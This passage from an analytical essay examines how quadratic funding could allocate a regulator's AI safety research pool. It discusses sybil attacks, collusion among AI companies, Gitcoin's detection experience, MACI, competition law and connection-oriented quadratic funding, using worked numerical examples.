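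The errors were large in both directions. In the eleventh and thirteenth rounds, Gitcoin flagged about 17% fewer accounts than human-reviewed samples suggested were fake. In the fourteenth, it flagged 62% more. That round's sample implied about 9,900 fake donors, so even if the system caught all of them, it also penalised about 6,200 honest ones. Gitcoin blamed this partly on a cut in human reviews, from the 12,000 reported in the *GR13 Governance Brief* to 3,000 in the next round, which saved it $10,000 to $15,000.

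Even these error rates depend on human judgment, because nobody knew for certain which accounts were fake. Bernardineli's estimate for the twelfth round rises from 16.4% to 26.3% if it includes accounts that staff had barred by hand. An estimate for the tenth round was 36%, but it came from a sample of only 94 accounts, which Gitcoin considered biased.

### What Passport changed

Gitcoin had also been rewarding donors who proved their identity. Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding In Grants Round 10 And Beyond* (2022) describes a scheme in which a new user's gift attracted half the normal match, and linking social media accounts and identity services could raise this to 150% of the normal match. Passport, which Gitcoin launched during the fourteenth round, collects evidence of identity in one place and turns it into a score. Nearly 15,000 people created a Passport in that round.

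By the Beta Round of April and May 2023, Gitcoin matched donations only from donors with a Passport score of at least 15. This moved the main check from after the donation to before it, so the flag rates of earlier rounds are a poor guide to later ones. Gitcoin still found sophisticated attacks that Passport had not stopped, and it refused to match donations from suspected bots, donations from known networks of fake accounts, and donations that projects made to themselves from their own wallets. It revised the results twice. For the final version, staff used a visualisation tool to find suspicious rings and then investigated them by hand.

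Gitcoin's *Using FDD Fraud Defense Tools in a Protocol Future* concedes that Passport scores alone aren't enough for "communities with high value decisions", since a single score will always let in some fakes and turn away some real people. The temptation to cheat also grows with the size of the pool, and a regulator's $10 million pool would be eight times the size of the whole Beta Round's.

Stricter checks can also hurt the projects they are meant to protect. The fourteenth-round brief describes a hypothetical round in which only 40 of 100 would-be donors complete any verification, and the rest have no say. If 400 of project B's 1,000 donors passed the check and the others gave up, B's quadratic total would fall from $100 million to $16 million. Project A's share of the pool would rise from 17% to 56% without any fraud by the firms, whose staff can fill in the forms.

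### When the contributors are companies

Passport tries to establish that one person is behind each account. That doesn't help with companies, because a firm can own a hundred real companies, each with its own bank account and tax number. Yaish and colleagues note that people already hide wealth from tax authorities by spreading it across seemingly unrelated shell companies.

Gitcoin's statistical methods wouldn't help much either. *Sybil Analysis*, Gitcoin's guide for people who run rounds, recommends looking for suspicious timing and amounts, and for donors who support only one project. Five honest firms that each give $1 million to project A in the last week would match that description. A model trained on tens of thousands of accounts would also have very little data to learn from in a fund with a few dozen corporate contributors.

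A better test is who controls the gift. The fund could add together all gifts under the same control before taking the square root. Twenty subsidiaries giving $50,000 each would then count as one contributor giving $1 million, and A's share would return to 17%. However, the fund would need to find out who controls each gift, which is difficult.

An ownership register, which records who owns or controls each company, would reveal ordinary subsidiaries if its entries were accurate and covered foreign companies. It might miss joint ventures, because registers commonly list only owners with more than 25%. A company that the five firms owned equally, at 20% each, could have no listed owner.

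Sybil contributions are harder to detect when they pass through contractors. A data-labelling company might have no shareholders in common with the AI firm that is its main customer. If the firm overpays for an order by $50,000 and asks the contractor to pass the money on to project A, the gift is a sybil contribution, but the register would show two unrelated companies. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare the invoice with the work. A contractor that gives its own money to please a customer is making a real gift under its own name, so that gift is not a sybil contribution.

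A trade body has members instead of owners, and perhaps no single firm controls it. If the five firms' trade body also gives A $1 million, it counts as a sixth contributor and A's raw subsidy rises from $20 million to $30 million. If the fund instead treats the gift as $200,000 from each member, the subsidy rises only to $24 million. An ownership register wouldn't show that the gift should be split this way, but a membership list and the body's accounts would.

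The hardest case to judge is a nonprofit that depends on one firm's grants. Its trustees may be independent, and the firm may never have told it what to support, but it could still fear losing next year's grant if it backed project B. If the firm chooses where the nonprofit's gift goes, the nonprofit is a false identity. If the trustees choose by guessing what the firm would like, the definition doesn't clearly apply. A fund could count the nonprofit's gift as the firm's in proportion to the firm's share of its income. This would catch front organisations, but it would also reduce the influence of independent groups with one large donor. An ownership register wouldn't help distinguish the two, because neither has an owner.

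If the fund accepted gifts from individuals, the cheapest way for a firm to pose as many contributors would be to reimburse its staff for donating. Suppose one firm asks 1,000 employees to give $100 each to project A and pays them back through a bonus. The scheme costs $100,000 and raises A's share of the pool from 17% to 69%. Every donor is a real person, so neither an identity check nor an ownership register would expose the scheme, and the evidence would be in the payroll records. Employees who give their own money because they like their employer's research are not sybils, even if their common stake affects the result.

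An ownership register would therefore catch most subsidiaries and very little else. A regulator would also need the power to make contributors declare where the money for each gift came from and to inspect their accounts. Buterin and colleagues recommend auditing small groups that attract large sums, with fines much larger than the fraud to make up for undetected cases. In the earlier example, one firm used 19 extra entities to redirect $2.3 million. If auditors caught one such scheme in five, the fine would have to exceed about $12 million, more than the entire pool, to make cheating unprofitable on average for a firm that valued the redirected money at its full amount.

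## Agreements among contributors

Even if a regulator could trace every gift to its true source, the five companies might still act together. Buterin and colleagues call collusion horizontal when contributors with similar goals coordinate their gifts, and vertical when an outsider, or a team that wants the money, pays contributors to give in a particular way.

Suppose the fund accepts gifts only from the five AI companies, and each gives $1 million. Three back project A, which aims to make training more predictable, and two back project B, which would test the companies' own models. A's raw subsidy is $6 million and B's is $2 million, so B gets a quarter of the $10 million matching pool. If the companies then agree that one of B's backers will switch to A, B loses all $2.5 million of its matching money, because QF adds nothing to a gift from a lone backer. This agreement is horizontal collusion.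 It would be vertical if a chip maker had promised the switching company earlier deliveries, or if project A's team had promised it a consulting contract.

The same agreement achieves much less when B also has 1,000 independent donors giving $100 each. The five companies would then have to give about $5 million each to win half the pool for A, spending $25 million to direct $5 million. If firms don't use false identities, collusion among a few of them is mainly a danger in a fund with few other contributors.

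### Why a cartel that shares cash tends to collapse

Buterin and colleagues argue that some cartels would break up even if nobody policed them. In their example, the match weight α is 0.1, and 100 people each give $1,000 to a project and split what it receives. The fund pays out 0.1 × 100² × $1,000, which is $1 million. Each member gets $10,000 back, a gain of $9,000.

Suppose one member of the cartel gives nothing but still takes an equal share. The other 99 gifts bring in $980,100, so each share falls from $10,000 to $9,801. The defector loses $199 from the share but saves the $1,000 gift, for a net gain of $801, and every other member has the same incentive to defect.

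The result holds for other sizes. If n members each give c dollars, a member who stays raises the matched money from α(n − 1)²c to αn²c. That is an increase of α(2n − 1)c, of which the member receives one nth. Since staying costs c, it beats leaving only when

α(2 − 1/n) > 1.

The term in brackets is always less than 2, so α has to be above one half however large the cartel is. Five members would need an α of at least 0.56, and Gitcoin's main categories ended 2020 far below that. (The calculation leaves out the unmatched part of the gifts, which the project also receives. With that included, the defector gains $792 and the threshold is exactly one half for a cartel of any size.)

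All this assumes that the defector still gets paid. If the organisers can see who gave and cut off anyone who didn't, a member who stays gains αnc − c, which is positive when αn exceeds 1. The cartel of 100 easily meets this condition. Buterin and colleagues make the same exception, writing that defection is attractive "unless activity can be carefully monitored" and the members can punish it.

### Why AI companies could hold an agreement together

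Five companies can easily monitor one another, especially if the fund publishes their gifts. They also deal with one another often. Several large AI companies already back the Alignment Project together, and a company that broke an agreement in one round would face the same partners in the next.

Nor do companies have to divide research the way a cartel divides cash. If project A finds a way to make training more predictable, all five can use the whole result. Suppose each firm values a dollar of research on A at v dollars. A firm that stays in the agreement still adds α(2n − 1)c to the matched money, but now it benefits from all of that increase instead of one nth. Staying pays when

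vα(2n − 1) > 1.

With 100 members and an α of 0.1, a member would stay if v, the value it places on a dollar of research, were just over 5 cents. With five firms, v would have to exceed $1.11, because each firm adds less to the match. But the firm's own gift also reaches the project, and counting the unmatched money changes the condition to v(1 + 2α(n − 1)) > 1, which five firms meet at 56 cents. Without any match, a firm would give only if it valued a dollar of research at a full dollar.

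The fixed pool changes the numbers slightly. In the two-project example, with B's 1,000 donors back in the fund, if a firm leaves, it saves $1 million and project A loses about $1.6 million, so the firm would stay if v were above 63 cents. Its gift also keeps about $600,000 of matching money away from B, so a firm that feared B's results might stay even if it cared less about A.

Companies do nothing wrong by agreeing to pay for research they all need. Buterin and colleagues point out that if people could coordinate perfectly, ordinary giving would produce the right amount of funding and nobody would need QF. Such agreements become a problem when the contributors also collect a subsidy designed for people who cannot coordinate.

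In the earlier five-company example, each company acting alone under full QF gives $1 million, and the project receives $25 million, the best amount for the five of them. If they choose their gifts together, they do best by giving $25 million each. The project then receives $625 million, of which the fund pays $500 million. The best amount is only $100 million even when the benefit to people outside the companies is counted.

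A company would still be tempted to break that agreement. If it cut its gift to $1 million while the others kept theirs at $25 million, its net benefit would rise from $25 million to $41 million, a one-time gain of $16 million. But if the others then went back to acting alone, its net benefit would fall to $9 million in each later round, $16 million less than under the agreement. If there is no fixed last round, the agreement holds as long as each company values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more now. Companies would probably meet that condition if the fund ran every year.

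### Backing each other's projects

Companies could also agree to fund each other's projects. Pasquini analyses two contributors who each have a project in the fund and c dollars to give. Each can put everything into its own project, or split the money equally between the two projects and hope the other does the same. With full matching and $1 million each, the gains after subtracting the gifts are as follows:

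| | First company's gain | Second company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each backs the other | $1 million | $1 million |
| Only the first backs the other | −$0.5 million | $1.91 million |
| Neither backs the other | $0 | $0 |

When both companies split their money, each project gets two gifts of $500,000 and a quadratic total of $2 million. When only one does, its own project gets one unmatched gift of $500,000, while the other project gets gifts of $500,000 and $1 million. The payoffs count each dollar a project receives as a dollar to its owner. This is roughly right if a company enters its own laboratory, whose work it would have paid for anyway.

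In a single round, each company does better by not backing the other, whatever the other does. Pasquini notes that Gitcoin's rounds came every two or three months with no announced end. Pasquini proves that mutual backing can last under these conditions, because each company can stop as soon as the other cheats. With the payoffs in the table, it lasts if each company values the next round at least about 48% as much as the present one.

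Larger rings can survive some cheating. If 25 members spread their money evenly across one another's projects under full matching, the ring is profitable as long as more than a fifth of them keep their word. If the pool is limited and the fund pays only a twentieth of the full subsidy, about 60% must do so. Pasquini still thinks rings could last under such conditions, though five companies would have little margin. If the fund paid a twelfth of the full subsidy, close to the figure in the two-project example, each company in a complete ring would gain 33 cents per dollar, and a single defector would reduce the others' profit to zero.

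The ring is safer if its projects draw on separate pools, because the projects then don't compete with each other for matching money. A regulator that set up one pool for testing and another for training methods would make trades between the two pools more attractive.

Pasquini looked for this behaviour in Gitcoin's seventh and eighth rounds by checking whether teams whose projects received gifts gave back to the givers' projects. About 20% of gifts were returned, which Pasquini treats as a minimum because records of team membership may be incomplete. Trading across categories was only slightly more common, at 23%, and teams in one main category returned gifts across categories less often than chance would suggest. Teams that use each other's software have an honest reason to support each other, and the data can't distinguish this support from a bargain. Pasquini concludes that the problem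 existed but was small.

A similar trade works in voting. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, studied a programme run by Optimism, a blockchain organisation, in which selected voters reward projects for work already done. Under quadratic voting, a voter who puts T tokens on one project gives it √T votes. If two voters with T tokens each want different projects to win, they can agree to split their tokens evenly between the two. Each project then gets 2√(T/2) = √2 × √T votes, about 41% more than if each voter had backed only their own project, for the same total number of tokens. QF squares the sum of the roots, so the same trade doubles a project's total in Pasquini's example.

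Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They measured how much an attack changed the division of money, with zero meaning no change. A colluding pair scored between 0.013 and 0.018 under quadratic voting. Attacks by voters scored 0.04 to 0.07 when the median vote decided each project's share, and 0.4 to 0.5 when the mean did. These scores are only roughly comparable because the attacks differed from rule to rule. Two colluders among 133 voters are also in a much weaker position than two among five. They mainly advise changing the voters regularly, since people who don't expect to meet again have less reason to keep a bargain, but concede that there may be few well-informed voters to choose from. A regulator that wants the judgement of the leading AI developers could hardly replace them every year.

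### How Gitcoin looked for collusion

In 2020, Vitalik Buterin, one of QF's designers, reported "blatant attempted bribery" of Gitcoin donors in *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*. By the ninth round, in early 2021, the cases were harder to classify. Maskbook, a software project, had issued a digital token and given some to everyone who had donated to it in earlier rounds. It had not promised this beforehand, and it withdrew from the round when people objected. Another project mentioned in chat rooms that it was raising money on Gitcoin and would soon have a token, implying without saying so that donors might receive some.

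In *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), Buterin describes collusion as a spectrum and suggests placing a gift on it by asking whether the donor wants what the project will produce or some reward for having personally paid. A private reward goes entirely to the donor, so the fund ends up subsidizing a motive that needed no subsidy. By this test, an AI company that gives mainly to please its regulator is also a problem, even though nobody has bribed it.

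Gitcoin couldn't deal with the Maskbook case by expelling projects, since a project can wait until the round is over before it rewards anyone. It could still counter coordinated giving by reducing the match when the same pairs of donors supported the same projects, and by letting people who had been asked to cheat report the offer. According to *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022), users sent about 35 reports in the eighth round, and one report is enough to expose a whole scheme. Reporting might work less well among five companies, because their staff would be informing on their own employer.

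Gitcoin also worked with BlockScience to find collusion in the pattern of donations. In *Colluding Communities or New Markets?*, Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett (2022) noted that when the pool is fixed, one group's gain is always another's loss. Defining collusion as joint action at others' expense would therefore include almost any community that rallies behind its projects. They instead used a dictionary-style definition that requires secrecy or an intention to deceive, but donation records don't show intentions.

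An analysis of Gitcoin's eighth round mapped the links between donors and projects and used an algorithm to divide the network into five communities. Of the three communities examined, two looked natural, with donors supporting a range of connected projects. The third had 966 donors and 85 projects, and many of the donors gave to a single project and had few links to the rest of Gitcoin. Either paid donors or newcomers might produce this pattern, and some of these donors seemed to belong to a community in China that was using Gitcoin for the first time. Gitcoin had created a separate pool to attract projects from East Asia, so an algorithm that penalized the pattern would have driven away the people Gitcoin was trying to recruit. The network data alone could not show which explanation was right, but checks by BrightID, an identity service, helped to clarify the case.

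Jiajia and colleagues proposed a way to look for collusion that was meant to work without recognising each new scheme. They compared the matching money a group received with the most it could have received by rearranging the same gifts, and called the difference the optimality gap. Colluders want as much matching money as possible, so their gap should be small, and reviewers could look more closely at any group with an unusually small one.

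In the two-project example, this method would flag everyone. Five companies giving $1 million each get the largest possible match by putting it all into one project, so project A's gap is zero whether the companies planned this together or each chose A alone. The gap for project B's 1,000 donors is also zero. Jiajia and colleagues acknowledge that close-knit honest communities can resemble attackers.

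Gitcoin's answer was to let people make the final judgement. *Deterring Adversarial Behavior at Scale in Gitcoin Grants* (Gitcoin, 2022) describes a process in which the community defines unacceptable behaviour, software and users flag suspected cases, reviewers consider the context, and penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. For borderline cases, it suggested treating a group of small donations as if they came from one account, which reduces their match without rejecting the donations. The process is reasonable, but it gives reviewers a good deal of discretion. Buterin worried that because Gitcoin had to keep its detection methods secret from attackers, a closed group might adjust the results by its own judgement. In a fund for AI safety research, the companies would have a strong interest in who the reviewers were.

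### Secret ballots

Gitcoin's *Bribery/Quid Pro Quo* explains that projects could promise tokens to their donors because the addresses that send donations are public. If a donor could not prove which project received the gift, a briber would not know whom to pay.

Buterin proposed MACI, a system that works like a secret ballot. Each contributor signs a message with a private digital key, encrypts it so that only a central server can read it, and posts it publicly. The server decrypts the messages, works out the result, and publishes a mathematical proof that it counted every valid message correctly. A contributor can secretly replace their key. Messages signed with the old key after that still look genuine, but the server ignores them, so a contributor can't use a signed message to prove to a briber how they gave. The server's operator can't falsify the result but can see how everyone gave,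 so contributors must trust the operator with their privacy.

The QF platform clr.fund was already using MACI in 2021, although the proofs took a lot of computation. Gitcoin adopted MACI for a privacy software round in its October 2025 programme. Its *gg24 privacy round retrospective* lists vote buying and bandwagon effects among the problems MACI was meant to prevent.

Secrecy helps less when there are only five contributors. The fund has to announce what each project receives, so if A's total is $1 million lower than the companies agreed, they know that somebody cheated, even if they don't know who. A briber can also base payment on the total a project receives. For example, the chip maker could promise all five companies a discount if A receives a certain sum, and each company would know that its own gift might decide whether they all get the discount.

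The larger drawback of secret gifts is that they reduce public scrutiny. A journalist can see from open gifts that five companies supported a harmless project and that none supported the tests of their own products, but nobody outside the fund can see this when gifts are secret. Buterin recognised that Gitcoin would no longer be able to show who gave to what, and suggested publishing how much each person gave in total without naming the projects. That would let donors show their generosity, but in an AI safety fund the public needs to know which projects each donor chose.

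Publishing the gifts some years later would restore some accountability. It would also allow late rewards like Maskbook's, so the delay would have to be long enough to make promises of them worthless. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the records and share them only with an auditor and the competition authority. Whether that is better than open gifts depends on which danger is greater. Bribery may well be the bigger worry with thousands of small donors, but with five large companies the public probably loses more from secrecy than it gains.

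### What competition law allows

Rivals can break competition law without fixing prices. An early case about research arose from American carmakers' joint work on pollution controls. The companies had cooperated on the technology since the 1950s and shared their patents royalty-free, supposedly to bring cleaner cars to market faster. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment, partly by agreeing not to introduce it before a common date.

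The case ended that October in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The companies admitted nothing, but they accepted a ban on agreements that would hold back one another's work on pollution controls and had to give others royalty-free licenses to the patents covered by their arrangement.

In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

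Joint research is often lawful. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later widened, requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. If the partners notify the government of the venture, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit against it can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture. In December 2024, the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described a safe zone for some joint research.

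European Union rules adopted in 2023 exempt many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, including some agreements in which one company pays another to do the work. The largest AI developers might well exceed that share together, in which case their agreement would need its own assessment but wouldn't automatically be illegal.

Five AI companies could probably announce a joint venture to fund project A, provided they left one another free to fund anything else. A private promise that none of them would support project B would be much riskier, since it would restrict research into how well their own products behave. The regulator's invitation to contribute would not ordinarily excuse such a promise. The fund could make such promises riskier still by requiring each company to declare any discussions with the others about its gifts, and by referring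 suspicious cases to the competition authority. Daimler escaped a fine by confessing first, which gives other companies a reason to do the same.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that an agreement existed. American courts don't accept similar behaviour by rivals as proof on its own, because each rival may have acted for its own reasons. Five companies that separately decide to give project B nothing have not broken competition law, even though B receives no more than it would have under a cartel.

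## Shared interests without any agreement

Suppose 1,000 employees at each of the five firms give $100 of their own money to project A, the research on making AI training more predictable. Nobody tells them to give or pays them back. Some find the work interesting, some own shares in their employer, and some want their colleagues to do well. As before, each firm gives $1 million to A, and 1,000 independent donors give $100 each to project B, which would test the firms' released models for deception.

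The employees' gifts total only $500,000, but they raise A's sum of square roots from 5,000 to 55,000. A's raw subsidy rises from $20 million to about $3 billion, and its share of the $10 million pool from 17% to 97%. B's matching money falls from $8.33 million to $320,000. Gifts from just 105 employees at each firm would be enough to get A half the pool.

Neither an auditor nor a competition authority would find anything wrong. An employee's gift is harder to distinguish from the firm's if the firm matches it. Buterin and colleagues mention that one of their employers matched charitable gifts by full-time staff up to $15,000 a year, and Anthropic has also matched its employees' donations.

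### Why goodwill leads to overfunding

Miller and colleagues proved that quadratic funding overspends if even one contributor cares about another's benefit. In their model, each person values a project at their own gain plus some fraction of other people's gains.

The argument follows the original proof until the last step. Let Wᵢ(F) be what contributor i cares about, which is their own benefit plus a fraction of everyone else's. Contributors now stop giving when ΣWᵢ′(F) = 1. Because this sum includes the benefit they get from helping others, their own marginal benefits add up to less than 1, so the last dollar spent was worth less than a dollar to the people it helped.

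In the earlier five-company example, QF led to $25 million in total funding, the best amount for the companies. If each company also valued a dollar of benefit to any of the other four at just 10 cents, total funding would rise to $49 million, and the companies' combined benefit, minus the cost of the research, would fall from $25 million to $21 million.

Overfunding a project is merely wasteful if the budget is unlimited, but if the pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people benefit from one project, and one person benefits just as much from a second. Everyone else benefits from neither project but cares about that one person as much as about themselves. The first project should get more of the pool because it helps twice as many people, but these sympathisers all give to the second. If there are ten sympathisers and everybody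 gives $1, the second project gets 98% of the pool, and its share approaches 100% as more sympathisers join.

Buterin and colleagues call it "a bit of a paradox" that quadratic funding is meant to build communities but works properly only if contributors don't already have strong ties to one another.

### Fault or honest demand

The employees' influence may not be a problem. Miller and colleagues point out that the most popular candidate is supposed to win an election. Five thousand people who know more about AI than most of the public have put their own money into project A. If the research would make their daily work easier, that is a personal benefit that QF is designed to count.

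The theorem also depends on excluding the pleasure people take in one another's gains. If that pleasure is counted, QF still funds exactly the right amount, because ΣWᵢ′(F) = 1. Miller and colleagues exclude it to avoid counting the same benefit twice. This is common in economics, and it seems right here, since an employee's pleasure at a colleague's success is a weak reason to spend public money.

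Some goodwill would even improve the result. If each of the five companies valued a dollar of benefit to outsiders at 20 cents, QF would reach the $100 million that is best for everyone, instead of $25 million. The theorem also applies to B's supporters. Many people who give $100 towards testing AI models for deception are presumably doing it partly for others, so B's original 83% may have been too high.

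One argument against the employees' influence is that they may not need the match. Buterin argues in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019) that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways to get their members to contribute, such as social pressure. People who share an employer, an office and a stock price are such a group. It is also strange to reward the number of employees, because if a firm doubled its staff, A could gain twice as many donors from that firm without the research becoming any more useful.

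A fund can't settle the matter by looking for bad intentions. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that the mathematics is the same for natural and planned coordination, so a funding rule should allow for both. That goes a bit far as a moral judgement, but it is right about the arithmetic. QF treats the employees' gifts as evidence that A deserves 30 times as much matching money as B. The gifts are decent evidence that A is worth funding, but poor evidence for a gap that large.

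### A limit for each pair of donors

Buterin's 2019 proposal starts by rewriting the QF formula. A project's raw subsidy is the same as the sum, over every pair of its donors, of 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Two people who give $100 each, for example, attract $200. Buterin multiplies each pair's subsidy by

M/(M + T),

where M is a constant that the fund sets, and T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both people supported. The more two people's giving overlaps, the less matching money the pair attracts. No pair can attract more than 2M in total, however much they give.

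Gitcoin adopted this limit in its fifth round, with M fixed at $25. Two people who give $100 each to the same project, and have no other projects in common, then attract $40 in matching funds instead of $200. Two companies that give $1 million each attract just under $50 instead of $2 million.

One reader of the proposal worried that if people who care strongly about climate change supported every climate project, the formula would treat their agreement as evidence of coordination, even if they had never met. Buterin conceded that the formula "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than ordinary QF does. He thought this was often worth accepting, because the formula gives less to a tribe acting alone and more to projects that bring different tribes together. He expected climate projects to do well under it because they attract people who otherwise agree on little.

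Another reader pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the limit by never giving to the same project and persuading strangers to support their projects. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a project that helps its supporters from one whose supporters have been fooled. An AI company with a good publicity department could also recruit strangers, without having to fool them.

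### Matching across groups

Connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF) replaces pairs of people with pairs of groups. The fund first needs a list of groups and a set of weights that say how strongly each donor belongs to each group. A donor's weights add up to one. The algorithm that Miller and colleagues published then calculates a project's raw subsidy as follows:

1. Start the subsidy at zero.
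2. Take two groups, g and h.
3. Add up the gifts from people who belong to g but not to h, after multiplying each gift by the donor's weight in g.
4. Do the same for people who belong to h but not to g, using their weights in h.
5. Multiply the two totals, take the square root, and add the result to the subsidy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other pair of groups, counting each pair in both orders.

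The fund then scales the subsidies to fit the pool, as in ordinary QF.

Suppose a project gets $100 each from two engineers at one company, a university academic, and a fourth person who works half the time at the company and half at the university. The fourth person belongs to both groups, so their gift doesn't count when the algorithm compares the two. That leaves $200 on the company's side and $100 on the university's. The square root of 200 × 100 is about 141, and counting the pair in both orders gives a raw subsidy of $283. QF would have given $1,200.

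If a project's donors fall into m separate groups that each give the same total, the raw subsidy simplifies to (m − 1) times all the gifts. Ten such groups that give $1,000 in total attract $9,000, however many people each group contains. A single group gets no match. If every donor forms their own group, CO-QF is identical to QF.

Miller and colleagues had first tried a stricter version. Under QF, a donor who quadruples a gift only doubles the matching money it attracts alongside other people's gifts, but a group that quadruples all its gifts also quadruples the matching money its members attract together. The stricter version gave groups the same diminishing returns as individuals by taking an extra square root wherever donors had a social connection. Gitcoin's donors had so many connections that almost every gift got the extra root, and the payments were nearly equal. Gitcoin's staff and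 project teams complained that they couldn't see how the rule favoured good projects, so the designers gave up the stronger guarantee.

### How CO-QF did at Gitcoin

Miller and colleagues count 38 funding rounds on Gitcoin's platform after it introduced CO-QF in late 2023. Of these, 32 used CO-QF or a hybrid with QF, and they distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The 89% adoption rate in the abstract is the share of the money, while the share of rounds is 84%. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) reports over $5.5 million in more than 20 rounds by October 2024. It also claims that CO-QF improved funding allocations by about 50%, but doesn't explain how Gitcoin measured this.

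Round managers could choose which rule to use, so these figures show that they liked CO-QF. To find out why, Miller and colleagues interviewed eight of them, all volunteers not employed by Gitcoin. Six complained that QF tended to reward the most popular projects. One said that donors choose projects they know or have connections to, and that some of the winners were better at marketing than at building software. Another thought the problem corrected itself, since donors eventually abandon a project that promotes itself but doesn't deliver. That correction could be slow in alignment research, where donors might wait years to learn whether a method worked.

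All eight managers thought CO-QF divided the money better than QF, and five said it showed more clearly what would benefit their community. But half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because recruiting more donors no longer guaranteed a larger match. One also raised the climate donors' complaint from experience, objecting that CO-QF penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion after watching a project deliver round after round.

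The project teams were less happy. In May 2024 they questioned how the money was divided, in a discussion under Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*. WalletX had the most donors in its category (689) and raised the most money, but came second in matching funds. BerryLab had about 650 contributions worth $1,600, but received less matching money than a project with about 90 contributions worth $200. Not all of this was due to CO-QF, because Gitcoin had also excluded 42% of the wallets in that round as probable fakes.

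ICDevs, a project whose supporters mostly came from outside the Ethereum community, is a clearer example. More than 80% of its donors passed the identity check, but by ICDevs's own count it ranked 271st of 274 projects in matching money per dollar raised. Gitcoin suggested that its donors might not have supported a diverse enough range of other projects. If so, CO-QF penalised a group of real people for giving to similar projects.

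Miller replied to such complaints that tying the match more closely to a project's popularity would be easy but would somewhat weaken protection against fakes. Miller said that no single setting was right and was inclined to ask the community.

Miller and colleagues simulated 25 people in five groups of five, all deciding how much to give to one project. They varied how much people cared about others, whether that concern stayed within the group, and how similar the members' tastes were, and ran 50 trials for each setting. CO-QF came closer than QF to the best possible result across the range they tested, even when people's sympathies were unrelated to their groups. But the fund's budget was unlimited, and there was no second project that could lose money. The simulations also didn't include anyone like a company with 10,000 times as much to give as an ordinary donor, so they provide little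 evidence about the employee case.

Two of the paper's three authors also have a stake in the design. Gitcoin names Miller as CO-QF's creator, and the paper discloses that one author worked part-time for Gitcoin while the second version was being designed and during parts of the research. Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research, helped design QF itself and co-wrote the book from which the paper takes its idea of plurality. These ties matter more for the interviews, because the first author coded all of them and all eight subjects helped run the rounds. They have no bearing on the theorem, which anyone can check.

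### The employees under each rule

Suppose the regulator applies CO-QF to the two-project example, treating each firm and its staff as one group and sorting B's donors into 50 groups of 20, perhaps by university or local association. The table shows project A's share of the pool under several rules.

| Rule | Firms give to A | Employees give to A | Both give to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF | 17% | 96% | 97% |
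| QF with a $25 pairwise limit | almost 0% | 96% | 96% |
| CO-QF, one group per firm | 80% | 29% | 82% |
| CO-QF, one group for the industry | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| QF with a cap of 60% per project | 40% | 60% | 60% |

A pairwise limit cuts the raw subsidy for the five firms' gifts of $1 million each to about $500 in total. But it doesn't reduce the employees' advantage over B's donors, because each pair of $100 donors gets the same discount whichever project they support, and A's employees form 25 times as many pairs. Changing M wouldn't help, because it would change the discount equally for both projects.

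CO-QF has nearly the opposite effect. It counts each firm's thousand employee donors as one group, so A would get only 29% if the firms themselves gave nothing. When the firms do give, however, CO-QF favors them much more than QF does, even though it is meant to limit block support. The five firms still count as five groups, so A's raw subsidy from their gifts stays at $20 million. B's thousand donors now count as only 50 groups, which cuts B's raw subsidy from $99.9 million to $4.9 million.

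A cap is the crudest rule in the table, but it works fairly well here. With a 60% limit, B gets $4 million even when the firms and their employees all back A, compared with $320,000 under plain QF. The regulator doesn't have to know who works where or whether anyone cares about anyone else. However, A's team could split its work into two projects with the same donors. Each half would get 48% of the pool, which is below the cap, and B would be back to 3%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to decide whether two proposals were really one project.

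The hybrid rule doesn't help much either. Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Round Retrospective* (2024) describes a round for 71 climate projects whose supporters formed a close community. In earlier rounds, CO-QF had made the payouts more even and discouraged teams that worked hard to find donors, while QF had drawn complaints from teams with smaller followings. The managers therefore divided half the money by each rule and capped each project at 10%. Dividing half the regulator's pool by each rule would give A about 89% of the total.

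Gitcoin recommends CO-QF for large and diverse communities and advises against it in close-knit ones. Alignment research is a small field in which people often know one another, so it may be close to the kind of community Gitcoin warns about.

### Who draws the groups

The regulator in the table gave A 82% of the pool by treating the five firms as five groups. If it had treated the whole industry as one group, A would have received nothing from the pool. Either choice is defensible, because the firms compete fiercely for customers and staff, but all of them could lose sales if B showed that AI models deceive their users.

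B's donors are just as hard to sort into groups. With donations to both projects unchanged, A's share would rise from 82% to 96% if the regulator put B's donors in ten groups instead of 50. With 221 equal groups, the two projects would receive the same amount.

Weights let the regulator compromise between grouping donors by firm and grouping them by investor. If one investor owns shares in all five firms, the regulator could put half of each donor's weight in their firm's group and half in a group for everyone connected to that investor. A's raw subsidy would then halve from $22 million to $11 million, and its share would fall to 69%. Plurality Network, a volunteer group, uses the CO-QF formula to discount agreement between people who share a workplace, and suggests also grouping people by geography or investor. But there is no theory for deciding whether the investor's group should get half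 of the weight, a tenth or none.

Asking donors which groups they belong to would be worse. A's supporters would do best by each naming a different group, such as a running club or a former university. If they all managed to do so, CO-QF would turn back into QF. Miller and colleagues leave open how to get people to report their groups honestly.

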